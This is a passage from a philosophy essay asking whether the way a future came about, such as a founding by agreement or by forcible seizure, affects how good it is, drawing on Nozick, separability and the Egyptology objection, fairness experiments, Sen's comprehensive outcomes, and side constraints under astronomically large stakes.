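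Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000) would resist the same move for objects. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. We might assign the value to the larger fact that Diana owned the dress, which includes the history. They reply that such facts, if valuable at all, get their value from the things in them. That may be right about dresses, but a whole future already includes its own history, so we don't need a larger fact to include it.

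The pen example also supports the third premise less than it first seems to. At most it shows that history can affect what something is worth for its own sake, and it is a case where a good and famous history adds value. If everyone forgot which pen Lincoln used and it lay in a drawer with twenty others, nobody could value it for its past. Someone who thinks it would still be worth more than the others can likewise say that the agreed future is worth more than the other one, but someone who thinks its special value would be gone has a reason to treat the two futures alike once the islanders have forgotten their origins.

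### A miserable future reached by faultless steps

If origins matter, we should also ask how much a good origin counts. Suppose the islanders unanimously agree to depend on a single crop. They fully understand the risks, and nobody lies to them or pressures them. A blight then ruins them, like the honest farmers mentioned earlier, and their welfare falls from 5 to 3 to 1 over three periods.

The faultless future totals 9, while a seized future that runs 5, 7, 9 totals 21, so the penalty for the seizure would have to exceed 12 for the faultless future to rank higher. If both futures then continue at their final levels, the gap grows by 8 every period. After another hundred periods the penalty would have to exceed 812, so a fixed penalty soon becomes trivial. We could make the penalty grow by subtracting something for every period spent under imposed institutions, but that would imply that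 each later period is worse because of its origin, a claim that Tucker's argument makes hard to defend.

The miserable future also shows that the agreed future in the original pair might be better either because agreement adds value or because force takes it away. Comparing those two futures can't tell us which. We need a third, in which the same constitution grows out of custom, with no founding agreement and no seizure. This future is as good as the agreed one if only force matters, and no better than the seized one if only agreement matters.

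The second answer has an odd result when people are badly off. Suppose welfare is −1 in each of three periods, so that every life is worse than nothing, and unanimous agreement adds 5. The total is 2, so a future in which everyone suffers counts as good because they all agreed to the steps that led there. A penalty for force never makes such a future good. So if history counts, the view that a wrongful origin makes a future worse is more plausible than the view that a blameless origin makes it better.

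### Experiments on fairness and history

Economists have tested whether people respond to how an inequality arose when its size stays the same. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,334 online workers and matched them in pairs after they had completed some tasks. One worker in each pair started with six dollars and the other with nothing. A separate group of 2,000 spectators, half in the United States and half in Norway, could then each move money between two workers but gained nothing themselves.

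Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided which worker got the six dollars, and others that the money had gone to the more productive worker. After a lottery, 53.5 per cent of the Americans and 78.4 per cent of the Norwegians divided the money equally. When it had gone to the more productive worker, only 15.3 per cent of the Americans and 35.6 per cent of the Norwegians did so. For another group, a lottery also decided who got the money, but the lucky worker lost two dollars for every dollar the other gained. This cost hardly changed the share who equalized, which was 58.1 per cent in the United States and 76.0 per cent in Norway.

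The starting shares were six and nothing under both the lottery and the productivity rule, so no time-slice principle based only on shares could justify treating the two cases differently. The spectators could hardly have been trying to encourage hard work, because the researchers had not announced the payments before the tasks. The researchers also told the spectators that the workers would never learn who had started with the money. Like someone judging the islands, the spectators knew a history that the people living with its results did not.

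These results may understate how many people think historically. After the lottery, 29.4 per cent of the Americans left the winner with everything, and the researchers classed people who did this as libertarians. On Nozick's theory a lottery winner is entitled to the prize, so these people may have cared how the winner got the money, even though they seem to ignore it. To find out whether they would ignore history altogether, the researchers would have needed a condition in which one worker had stolen the six dollars.

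An earlier experiment separated choice from luck. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about 50 dollars). A random draw determined whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. Students chose how much to invest and then proposed how to divide what they and a partner had produced.

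Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and the other invests 100 at the low rate. They produce 800 and 200, or 1,000 together. A strict egalitarian gives each 500. A libertarian lets each keep what they produced. A liberal egalitarian ignores the rates, which were a matter of luck, and divides the total in proportion to investment, giving about 667 and 333. The researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. On those figures, more than half thought the fair division depended on what each person had done earlier. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate these percentages because the students' proposals also reflected self-interest, and 31 per cent of the proposals left the partner with nothing.

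Both experiments are evidence against the idea that people judge fairness by final shares alone, but we can learn much less from them about the islands. Nobody in the experiments took anything by force, and they varied whether someone had earned the money, not whether anyone had agreed to the arrangement. The participants also divided small sums, and nobody asked them which of two worlds was better. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger project by the same group, with more than 65,000 participants, but it is also about when people accept inequality.

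Research on procedures bears more directly on the question of agreement. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) use "procedural utility" for the well-being people get from how decisions are made, apart from the outcomes. In one study they review, researchers asked 900 people about ways to choose a site for a noxious facility. Negotiation was acceptable to 79 per cent, a referendum to 39 per cent and a lottery to 32 per cent. Only 20 per cent accepted paying communities to take the facility.

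Frey and his co-authors also describe a survey of more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where the cantons differ in how far citizens can vote on laws directly. People in cantons with stronger direct voting rights were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect was about three times larger for citizens than for foreigners. Foreigners live under the same laws but cannot vote, so they attribute much of the citizens' extra satisfaction to taking part. Citizens and foreigners differ in other ways, though the analysis allowed for many of them, including income and employment.

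This is good evidence that having a say makes people better off. But procedural utility is a kind of well-being, so it belongs in the welfare figures, which are the same in both futures. An end-state theorist can accept the Swiss result and still rank the two futures equally. Frey and colleagues grant that a procedure counts as an outcome if "outcome" covers everything that people value.

Chlass, Gueth and Miettinen (2014), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, designed procedures with the same expected outcomes. Participants still preferred some procedures to others, and these preferences were linked to how they made moral judgements. This result makes it less likely that people value procedures only for the results they expect from them. It leaves open whether people would think a procedure had made the world worse once everyone subject to it was dead and nobody remembered it.

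## Whether the distant past should affect the ranking of futures

Three centuries after the founding, the islanders still have choices to make, such as whether to settle an empty island to the north. None of these choices can change how the founding happened. Philosophers and economists have a general argument that facts like this, which are the same whatever we choose, should not affect how we rank the futures that are still possible. If the argument works, a future's origin might still affect how good it is as a whole, but it would never give later people a reason to prefer one future to another.

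### Separability and ancient Egypt

The argument rests on separability, the condition that people unaffected by a choice do not alter which option is better. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, states it for outcomes, meaning complete histories of the world. Let A and B be two outcomes, and let C be some further events, such as a few lives in ancient Egypt. A ⊕ C is the outcome that contains everything morally significant in A together with everything morally significant in C. Separability then requires that

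A is at least as good as B if and only if A ⊕ C is at least as good as B ⊕ C.

Adding the Egyptians to both outcomes may make both better or both worse, but it must not change their ranking. Wilkinson grants that it matters morally whether the Egyptians were happy or suffered, and claims only that choices that don't affect them should not depend on it. The sum view keeps the ranking the same because the Egyptians add the same amount to each total.

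Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it lets the distant past affect the ranking of futures. Suppose 100 people lived in the past and we can add ten more, each at level 5, without affecting anyone else. If the past average was 4, the overall average rises to about 4.09, so on this view adding them is good. If the past average was 6, the overall average falls to about 5.91, so adding them is bad, even though the ten new lives are the same in both cases. A couple deciding whether to have a child would therefore have a reason to research how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which is absurd. Even if the couple already knew this, the Egyptians' welfare would seem to have no bearing on their decision. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit the objection to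 Jeff McMahan and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit.

Separability is harder to defend for gambles than for outcomes. Wilkinson describes a problem that Jeffrey Russell raised. A game pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without limit. One option plays the game only if a coin lands heads, the other only if it lands tails, so the two are equally good. Now suppose that some events in Egypt, which neither option affects, were worth exactly what the heads option pays. Counting those events, the heads option yields 0, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, while the tails option yields 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same probabilities. The tails option is now better, so unaffected events have changed the ranking. Wilkinson thinks a careful version of the argument survives. The problem also depends on prizes that grow without limit, so it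 does little to help someone who wants to rank ordinary futures by average welfare.

### Independence of the utilities of the dead

Full separability is a strong assumption, and a critic might accept that the Egyptians are irrelevant but insist that our neighbours matter. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, start from a much weaker assumption. In their model, the same three or more people live under every option, though not necessarily at the same times. Each option specifies each person's lifetime utility (how well their whole life goes), birth date and length of life.

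The axiom "independence of the utilities of the dead" applies to two options in which everyone either died before a given period or is born in that period or later. If each of the dead has the same lifetime utility, birth date and length of life under both options, then how well they lived must not affect the ranking. The axiom does not cover anyone whose life overlaps with the lives at stake, so it has no force on its own if all generations overlap.

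Blackorby and colleagues add three other conditions. Anonymity requires that it make no difference who is who. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking when utilities change slightly. Intertemporal strong Pareto has two parts: if everyone has the same lifetime utility under two options, the options are equally good, and if some people have more and nobody has less, the option that gives them more is better. The theorem is that a ranking meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks options by a sum

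g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the lifetime utilities and g is some continuous function that rises as utility rises. If g leaves utilities as they are, the result is utilitarianism. If g is the square root, a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

An example shows how this weak axiom leads to a strong result. Suppose a choice affects only Ann and Bob, while their neighbour Cleo fares equally well under both options. By the Pareto condition, it makes no difference when people live, provided their lifetime utilities stay the same. So we can move Cleo's whole life into the remote past without changing the ranking. The axiom then implies that her welfare can't affect which option is better. Since moving her didn't change the ranking, her welfare can't affect it when she lives next door either. Together with the Pareto condition, independence of the dead therefore implies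 independence of everyone the choice leaves unaffected, and an older theorem shows that, given the other conditions, only sums have that property.

The result excludes some attractive views. One egalitarian view ranks outcomes by total welfare minus half the gap between the best-off and worst-off people who ever live. Ann and Bob can have a welfare of 5 each, or 4 and 7. If the only other person who ever lived was an ancient Egyptian with a welfare of 5, the equal option is better, by 15 to 14.5. If the Egyptian had a welfare of 10, the unequal option is better, by 18 to 17.5. Anyone who finds this as odd as the example about average welfare has to give up either measuring inequality across all of history or one of the other conditions.

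When the number of people can vary, the corresponding result allows a "critical level", which a new life must exceed to make the world better. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) derives this family of rules from the same axiom. If the critical level is 3 and utilities are not adjusted, each of the ten people at level 5 adds 2, however well the Egyptians lived. A chapter in the 2005 book by the same economists, *Independence of the Existence of the Dead*, extends the axiom so that the ranking does not depend even on whether the dead existed.

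### Why history still has to matter a little

Despite the axiom's name, the working-paper version of *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) argues that an ethically acceptable principle must take history into account "to some extent". The reason is that some people alive yesterday are still alive today, and we can't work out how well their lives go as wholes without counting the years they have already lived.

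Suppose Dora has had 4 units of welfare so far and Eli has had 16. A doctor can give Dora 5 more or Eli 6 more, after which both will die. If we add the square roots of their lifetime totals, helping Dora yields 3 + 4 = 7 and helping Eli yields 2 + 4.7 = 6.7, so the doctor should help Dora. If we ignored their earlier years, we would compare only a gain of 5 with a gain of 6 and choose Eli.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Temporal Consistency*, consider a stronger axiom on which the ranking of options with a common past ignores everyone's past utility, including that of the living. Combined with standard conditions, it implies the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. To see how this could happen, suppose again that a new life must exceed a critical level of 3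 to make the world better. A woman of ninety has 2 units of enjoyment ahead of her. If we ignore her first ninety years, those 2 units count the same as a new life below the critical level, so it would be better if she died now. We can avoid this by lowering the critical level to zero, but then enough lives barely above zero will outweigh any number of excellent ones. Blackorby and colleagues therefore abandon the stronger axiom and let the past count for lives that may continue into the present.

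This is a narrow way for history to matter, and Nozick would not have called it historical. Dora's earlier years count because they contained little welfare, whether she was robbed or merely unlucky.

### Contemporaries beyond reach

One response to the Egyptology objection is to average only within generations. The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed that we find the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and then add up the averages. Ancient Egyptians were born in other periods, so their welfare can't affect whether it is good to have a child now.

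Tarsney and colleagues answer that the Egyptians are irrelevant for some reason other than being long dead. They imagine a woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child. On Grill's view, having a child with a good life could be bad if people were thriving at the time in Egypt, across an ocean nobody could cross. If other species count, a couple might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because their happy child would have a larger effect on the average in another year. The same problem arises with aliens in galaxies too remote for any message to arrive within a human lifetime. In that case it is also unclear who belongs to which generation, because according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first.

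Grill's view can also favour a change that harms everybody. In one of Tarsney's cases, two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one with 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one unit, the first period has one person at 30 and the second has two at 10 and 20. The averages are then 30 and 15, which add up to 45, so the score rises even though all three people are worse off. The "Okies" in the title refers to Will Rogers' joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

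Despite these cases, unaffected people may sometimes be relevant. Tarsney and colleagues allow that an egalitarian might object only to inequality between people in some morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. On that view, how well off the neighbours are might count against having a child who would be much poorer. One may disagree, but this isn't absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is.

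### Whether historical principles fail the same test

Historical principles, in Nozick's sense, concern what people did. Suppose two families are equally well off and a field will go to one of them. On such a principle, it matters whether the first family's great-grandfather stole the field from the second family's. Since the two men's welfare does not affect who should have the field, the principle does not conflict with what the axiom requires about the utilities of the dead.

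The simplest historical view even allows us to ignore past wrongs when we rank futures. The formula used earlier subtracts 3 points for each change that somebody imposed by force. If the islands began with a seizure, then settling the northern island and leaving it empty both lose the same 3 points, and the islanders can choose between them without knowing how their constitution arose. Blackorby and colleagues prove versions of their theorem that fit this idea. When they weaken the Pareto condition so that birth dates and lengths of life may matter for their own sake, the ranking is still a sum, with each person's contribution depending on those facts as well as on welfare. Their model doesn't include theft or force, but a historical view could have the same form.

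Other historical views do face the objection. Suppose a future is better the larger the share of its changes that people made freely, and we are considering four reforms, three free and one forced. If five of the ten earlier changes in history were free, the reforms raise the share from 50 to 57 per cent. If nine of the ten were free, they lower it from 90 to 86 per cent. Whether the reforms make the future better would then depend on how some forgotten dynasty came to power, even if it had no connection with us. The average view of welfare is mistaken in the same way. Someone who thinks that wrongs make a future worse should count them rather than take a proportion. They should also not give special value to a history without any wrongs, because the first wrong would then make the future worse by more than the hundredth, and we would need to know whether any had come before.

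In the case of the field, the past does affect which option is better, and a defender of Nozick openly says that it should. A house buyer's lawyer may go through decades of deeds to check that the seller owns the house, and nobody thinks this absurd, because the deeds concern the house being sold. Wilkinson's informal statement of the intuition also concerns events that are "unaffected by and unrelated to" what we do, and a theft of the field is related to who should farm it now. The formal condition makes no exception for related events. It assumes that we can describe what is morally significant in A and in C separately and then combine the descriptions. But if A contains a family receiving a field and C contains an earlier theft, we can't tell whether the family is recovering its property until we know whether the same field was stolen. The defender can reasonably refuse to apply the condition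 to events connected in this way.

That refusal creates problems. One is that the connections may go back a very long way. Tarsney and colleagues point out that morally significant relations do not generally pass along a chain, so we may have no such relation to an ancient Egyptian even if a series of them links us. On Nozick's theory, however, entitlement does pass along a chain. If someone stole a field under Ramses II and every later owner received it by gift or honest sale, none of them was entitled to it unless someone had rectified the theft. An inscription in a tomb could then settle who ought to have the field today, and research into ancient Egypt would be relevant after all. A defender must either accept this or explain why such claims weaken with age. And because almost all the relevant records have been lost, people will often be unable to know which of two futures is better.

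The defender must also give up the first part of the Pareto condition, which makes the agreed future and the seized one equally good if everyone has the same lifetime utility in both. Because this premise already rules out any difference between them, the theorem gives no independent reason to ignore how the islands were founded. But Blackorby and colleagues have an argument for the premise. If birth dates mattered even when everyone's welfare stayed the same, moving someone to a better date would be an improvement even if it slightly lowered that person's welfare and raised nobody else's. The same reasoning applies to force. F4, in the earlier table, runs 2, 5, 9 with a forced change and scores 13. A peaceful future that runs 1.5, 4.5, 8.5 scores 14.5, so the historical view ranks it higher even if it has the same people and every one of them is worse off.

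Tarsney and colleagues find such a verdict utterly implausible in Grill's case. It is less implausible here, because the peaceful future avoids a wrong, whereas moving one person from one generation to another provides nothing to weigh against the loss. A critic can still point out that avoiding the wrong makes nobody better off, at least in terms of welfare.

The critic's best remaining point is that title searches are the wrong model. A title search establishes who has a claim to a house, not whether the world will be better with one owner or another. As with the thief's goods discussed earlier, someone can hold that we ought to return the field and still think the future would be exactly as good if we didn't. The example of the field can't refute this, because it shows only that the past affects what people owe one another.

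### Kahane on responding to the past

Kahane offers a different reason for letting the past count in present decisions. On the view he calls valuism, mentioned earlier, the good and evil in past events give us reason to know about them. He regards knowledge and concern as fitting responses to that good and evil. He claims that past events give living people reasons, including some that can conflict with their own interests, but he does not claim that those events change how good present lives are.

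To test whether we care about history only for its uses, Kahane imagines that benevolent aliens offer us technology and knowledge that would solve our most pressing problems. In return, we must close our museums and history departments and send the archives to the landfill. The aliens think we would be better off without the past, and they may be right. Kahane still finds the idea of accepting appalling. He compares indifference to history to hearing someone scream in a room we can't enter and carrying on as if nothing had happened.

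If Kahane is right, how well the dead lived can affect what we should do. A day of mourning for a massacre, for example, is fitting only if the massacre took place. In this respect Valuism is further from the axiom than Nozick's theory is, because it depends directly on past suffering and happiness as well as on past conduct. Wilkinson mentions a similar case, in which satisfying people's desires is good for them even after death, so whether it is better to light a candle in a Roman general's tomb can depend on whether he wanted one there. Wilkinson treats this case as related to the Egyptology objection, but it seems much less strange, because the candle is for the general and his wishes are obviously relevant.

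Kahane's view may conflict with separability less than it seems to. He holds that past suffering still makes the world worse overall, and someone who accepts separability can agree, since the suffering makes every option worse by the same amount. The two disagree about the value of our response to that suffering. Kahane writes mostly about reasons to respond to it, and he admits that such reasons are incompatible with most theories that judge acts by their results. The exception he mentions is Thomas Hurka's view that it is good in itself to love what is good and hate what is bad. On that view, a future in which people mourn real victims would be better than one in which they forget them. But Hurka thinks that such attitudes have negligible value when their object is in the distant past.

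Kahane also leaves open how strong these reasons are compared with others. His aliens offer immense benefits, which he describes in general terms. If refusing their offer meant that a million children would die of a disease the aliens could cure, many people who share his horror at throwing away the archives would still throw them away. The case is good evidence that we have some reason to remember the dead, but much weaker evidence that this reason should often change which future we choose.

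### When our own time is the distant past

Kahane estimates that about 107 billion people have ever lived, of whom some 7 billion are alive, and concludes that the past contains vastly more value than the present. If humanity survives for another hundred thousand years with a hundred million births a year, ten trillion people will be born after us, more than a thousand for each person now living, and nearly all of them will regard our time as the distant past.

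Under this axiom, how we live and treat one another still matters to the ranking of futures. The axiom applies only to people whose lives are over and went equally well under every option still available. That will include us when someone in the year 50,000 is making a choice, but for now our lives can still go better or worse depending on what we do, so our welfare counts in full when we compare our own options.

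The same holds for wrongs on the simple historical view. When the islands' founders were deciding whether to bargain for the ports or seize them, a seizure would have subtracted 3 points and an agreement would not have. Their descendants can leave those 3 points out of every later comparison, because none of their options avoids the loss. The founders could not have excused the seizure by saying that later generations would be right to disregard it, just as a pharaoh could not have excused a massacre by predicting that we would disregard it when deciding whether to have children.

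## Counting the route as part of the outcome

On the simple historical view, a seizure of power is one more bad thing that a future can contain. This suggests we could end the dispute between end-state and historical principles by including how each future came about in its description, then ranking the futures and choosing the best. The proposal depends on a distinction drawn by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

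### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

Sen distinguishes the "culmination outcome", which is the final result alone, from the "comprehensive outcome", which also includes the actions and processes that led to it. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) gives the example of a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if her host told her to sit in it, but she won't rush to take it herself, so she settles for a worse one. If we look only at who ends up in which chair, she seems not to know what she wants. Her behaviour makes sense once we count being given the best chair and grabbing it as different outcomes.

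In *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000), Sen brought the distinction into ethics, arguing that a responsible chooser should evaluate comprehensive outcomes. In *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach* (2021), Qizilbash repeats a later example of Sen's, in which a presidential candidate wants to win the election fairly, not merely win it. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen writes that sentencing someone without a proper trial can infringe their human rights whatever a fair trial would have decided.

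Three centuries after the founding, the agreed future and the seized future have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive ones. Someone could therefore rank the agreed future higher and still claim to judge by outcomes alone. Qizilbash calls this kind of view "broad consequentialism" and contrasts it with a "narrow" kind in which only culmination outcomes count.

Changing the description doesn't end the dispute. Anyone who ranks the seized future lower because of its founding still holds a historical principle, whether or not they call the founding part of the outcome. A utilitarian can read a full description of both futures and still count only welfare. But Sen's distinction does show that someone who cares about history can also rank outcomes and choose the best, which people often assume only an end-state theorist can do.

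A full description also leaves open how much the route should count. Qizilbash adapts an example of Sen's that starts from women's biological advantage in life expectancy. In one society, which doesn't discriminate, a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71. In another, discrimination against women means that both can expect 74. The total is 148 years in each, so someone who cares only about lifespans and their distribution will prefer the society that discriminates. Sen thinks that avoiding discrimination can reasonably outweigh the more equal lifespans, a judgement we can't state without describing how the lifespans came about.

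Sen leaves such weights to public discussion and accepts that people may not agree on them. Two outcomes may then have no ranking relative to each other. In that case he asks only that we choose an option that no available alternative ranks above, even if we can't show that it is at least as good as all of them.

### A utilitarianism of rights

Suppose an officer on each of five islands is about to seize power. Mara can stop all five, but only by seizing power herself on a sixth island, where nobody has threatened anyone. Everyone will be equally well off whatever she does. If each seizure subtracts 3 points from the value of the outcome, the outcome loses 3 points if she acts and 15 if she doesn't, so a ranking of comprehensive outcomes requires her to seize power. Many people who object to seizures of power would say that she must not.

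In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick called a theory with this structure a "utilitarianism of rights". It replaces the utilitarian goal of maximizing happiness with that of minimizing violations of rights, weighted by seriousness. Such a theory doesn't value rights only for their effects on happiness, but it could still require an official to punish a man he knows to be innocent, if that would calm a mob about to kill people and burn part of a town.

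Nozick instead treated rights as "side constraints". In its simplest form, the rule is to exclude every act that violates the constraints and choose the remaining act that best achieves the goal. Mara never compares one seizure with five, because she has already ruled out seizing power. Increasing the penalty for each seizure would not have the same effect. At 3,000 points per seizure, her coup would lose 3,000 points and her restraint 15,000, so restraint would still score worse.

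It may seem irrational to care so much about seizures of power and then refuse to prevent five of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this apparent paradox to two assumptions: that acts are wrong because their results are bad, and that we can add up the badness of several results. Nozick rejects both. He holds that people are ends in themselves and that Mara owes it to the sixth island's people not to use them, even to help others. He says there is no larger social being that loses in one place and gains more in another. The people on the sixth island would lose their say so that other people could keep theirs.

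That is a reason to treat sacrifices between people differently from sacrifices within a life, where the person who goes to the dentist is the one who avoids the toothache. But as the encyclopedia points out, a utilitarian can hold that it is simply rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it, without believing in any larger social being. Nozick's conclusion also goes further than his premise. If your gain doesn't make up for my loss, I may have no duty to accept the loss, but showing that you wrong me by imposing it takes a further argument. The people on the five other islands make that argument harder to supply, because they are separate individuals too.

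### Ranking outcomes from the agent's position

A defender of comprehensive outcomes might also reply that Mara should rank outcomes from her own position, giving special weight to what she does herself. If her own seizure of power counts ten times as much as anyone else's, her coup subtracts 30 points and her restraint subtracts 15, so she should refrain. She then acts as the constraint requires while still choosing the outcome she ought to rank highest.

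Sen explored this idea without fully recommending it. In *Against Evaluator Relativity*, Regan (1983) discusses Sen's comparison between judging a state of affairs and viewing a mountain. Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective. Sen suggests that a state of affairs may similarly be better from one person's moral position than from another's.

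Regan finds the comparison unconvincing. Viewers to the south and east of Everest see the mountain differently because different patterns of light reach them. Suppose a boy called Tommy breaks his leg. His father says it is terrible, while a neighbour says it is a shame but not so bad. Nothing like the two patterns of light explains how both could be right about how bad it is. Regan thinks the nearest we can get is that the father ought to care more, which is a different idea.

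Even if outcomes can be better from one position than another, that doesn't fully explain what Mara should do. She can truthfully say that her coup makes things worse from her position and better from everyone else's. Regan asks why she should act on the first judgement when the second has the same standing. Replying that the position is hers doesn't answer him, since the theory was supposed to explain what she should do by how good the results are. He admits that this argument is weaker than his objections to other readings of Sen, and that perhaps goodness need not explain rightness so completely.

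The practical consequences are more troubling. Under the theory, Mara should refrain from the seizure. But if she asks her friend Tomas for advice, he should urge her to go ahead, because from his position one seizure by Mara is better than five by other people. Regan calls this insincere moral advice, because Tomas would be trying to get her to do what he knows is wrong for her.

Regan also shows that people who follow such a theory can defeat their own aims. Two governments might each have three officers planning a coup, and enough guards to stop either one of their own plotters or two of the other's. If each government cares ten times as much about coups by its own officers as about coups by the other's, each will stop one of its own, and two coups will take place on each side. If they guarded against each other's plotters instead, only one coup would take place on each side, which both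 governments would prefer.

For anyone comparing long-term futures, the theory's biggest drawback is that it no longer gives everyone the same ranking. Mara must prefer the future with five seizures, while nearly everyone else, including all her descendants, ranks it below the future with one. We can't say which future is better until we specify who would bring it about. A council of several governments could use the theory to choose a common aim only if their rankings happened to coincide.

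Ranking outcomes from the agent's position doesn't always reproduce a constraint either. Suppose Mara knows that if she doesn't seize power today, she will give in to temptation and seize it five times later. All six seizures would be her own, so she would rank one today above five later, but a constraint would still forbid today's. To get the same verdict, she would have to give special weight to what she does now, and her ranking would then change from day to day. Nozick anticipated a related device, giving infinite weight to one's own violations. He called such ways of turning constraints into goals "gimmicky" and didn't think they made a view an end-state one.

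### When the future is very large

If we keep a single ranking, we have to decide how bad a wrong is compared with everything else a future contains. Even a heavy penalty for wrongs can look tiny compared with the value of the whole future. Suppose a group seizes control of the world and wrongs a billion people, and each wrong counts as much as losing 100 good lives. The total penalty is 10⁹ × 100 = 10¹¹ lives, about the number of people who have ever lived.

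In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper on policy criteria for a world with machines far more intelligent than people, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) estimate how many lives the future could hold. They think self-replicating spacecraft could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, whose resources might support about 10³⁵ human lives over the rest of the universe's lifespan. For minds running on computers, the figure is about 10⁵⁸ or more. These estimates assume that nobody else is already using the stars and that people, or their machines, solve some very hard engineering problems.

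Now suppose that the seizure makes the final condition better by one part in a trillion, with the improvement worth as much as adding that fraction of 10³⁵ good lives. The gain is

10³⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 10²³ lives,

which is a trillion times the penalty. The two would balance only if the improvement were one part in 10²⁴, or a trillionth of a trillionth. On these figures, a ranking that counts the wrong is almost indistinguishable from one that ignores it.

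Raising the penalty doesn't help much. To cancel a gain of 10²³ lives, wronging each of the billion people would have to count as much as losing 10¹⁴ good lives, nearly a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. A penalty that large would give absurd results in ordinary cases. It would imply that letting everyone on Earth die is better than wronging one person, as long as the deaths wronged nobody and did not reduce the number of people who lived later.

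Uncertainty makes the problem worse. If we multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, people could justify seizing power without being confident that it would improve anything. When the alternative is extinction, one extra chance in a trillion of a future with 10³⁵ good lives is worth 10²³ lives. The same arithmetic can also count against a coup, since slightly raising the risk of a bad final condition would do equally large expected harm. In practice, that may be a very strong reason not to seize power, but it is an instrumental reason, and the wrong of seizing power still adds almost nothing to it.

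Enormous wealth can make fair procedures easier to justify if further wealth brings smaller and smaller benefits. Bostrom and colleagues note that, in a rich enough economy, even someone who cares very little about a value may pay for it. A planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only a tiny bit about animals would eventually discourage factory farming. On the sum view, however, the benefits don't shrink, because one more good life adds as much to a future of 10³⁵ lives as to a future of ten. Giving up even a trillionth of the larger future for the sake of fair procedure would therefore still be a huge loss.

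### Four ways to keep the wrong from disappearing

The obvious repairs are to make the penalty for wrongs grow with the value of the future, to rank process before results, to forbid wrongs unless the stakes pass some threshold, or to leave wrongs out of the ranking. These repairs lead to different verdicts in two cases. In the first, a seizure that wrongs a billion people improves the final condition by a trillionth. In the second, a seizure of the same size prevents five others like it, as in Mara's case, and everything else is equal.

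| How the wrong counts | Seizure improves the final condition by a trillionth | Seizure prevents five others |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 10¹¹ lives per seizure | Seize | Seize |
| Proportional penalty of 1 per cent of all lives per seizure | Refrain | Seize |
| Absolute priority: fewest seizures first, results only to break ties | Refrain | Seize |
| Threshold: no seizure unless the gain exceeds 10¹⁵ lives | Seize | Refrain |
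| Constraint: no seizure, whatever the ranking | Refrain | Refrain |

The threshold forbids the seizure in the last column because, at 10¹¹ lives each, preventing five others is worth only 5 × 10¹¹.

A proportional penalty grows with the size of the future, but this means that a wrong becomes worse because of people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose one option contains a seizure and 102 good lives, and another contains no seizure and 100 good lives. With a 1 per cent penalty, the first is worth 100.98 and ranks higher. Now add 1,000 good lives in a distant place that neither option affects. The first option is then worth 1,090.98 and the second 1,100, so the ranking reverses. This is the Egyptology objection again, except that the irrelevant people can live at any time. In a future of 10³⁵ good lives, the penalty for one seizure would equal the value of 10³³ good lives, so preventing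 it would be worth almost any sacrifice by the people now alive.

A supporter might answer that later people are victims too, since someone else settled their institutions without asking them. The wrong would then grow as more people are born. But nobody alive three centuries after the agreed founding consented to that constitution either. If the wrong is being born under institutions one didn't choose, the agreed future contains nearly as much of it.

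Absolute priority for process means that no improvement in results, however large, can make up for a single extra wrong. Few people value even their own rights this way. Nozick observed that we would rather live in a desirable society where others sometimes violate our rights than survive alone on a desert island where nobody could. If the priority covers every kind of wrong, a lifeless planet ranks above a flourishing civilization in which one person forges a will. Limiting it to grave wrongs is more plausible, but then the slightest change in the probability of a grave wrong takes precedence over everything else. Almost any large decision changes that probability a little, so results would hardly ever affect which option ranks higher.

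With a threshold, people may not commit a wrong for a small gain but may do so for a very large one. Nozick gives a similar example, in which someone borrows a tool on condition that they don't use it in a certain way unless the gain is above a specified amount. He adds that the object is still a tool, which suggests that a person whose rights give way to a large enough gain is still partly a resource for others. Some philosophers think his argument supports only a limit of this kind. Richard Arneson complains in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If that is right, the fact that people lead separate lives may justify strong protection but not absolute protection.

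It is hard to decide where to set a threshold. A limit of 10¹⁵ lives is far beyond anything at stake in ordinary politics, yet an improvement of a trillionth exceeds it by a factor of 100 million. An improvement of one part in 100,000 would still reach a limit of 10³⁰. If the limit rises with the size of the future, then what we may do again depends partly on people our choice doesn't affect.

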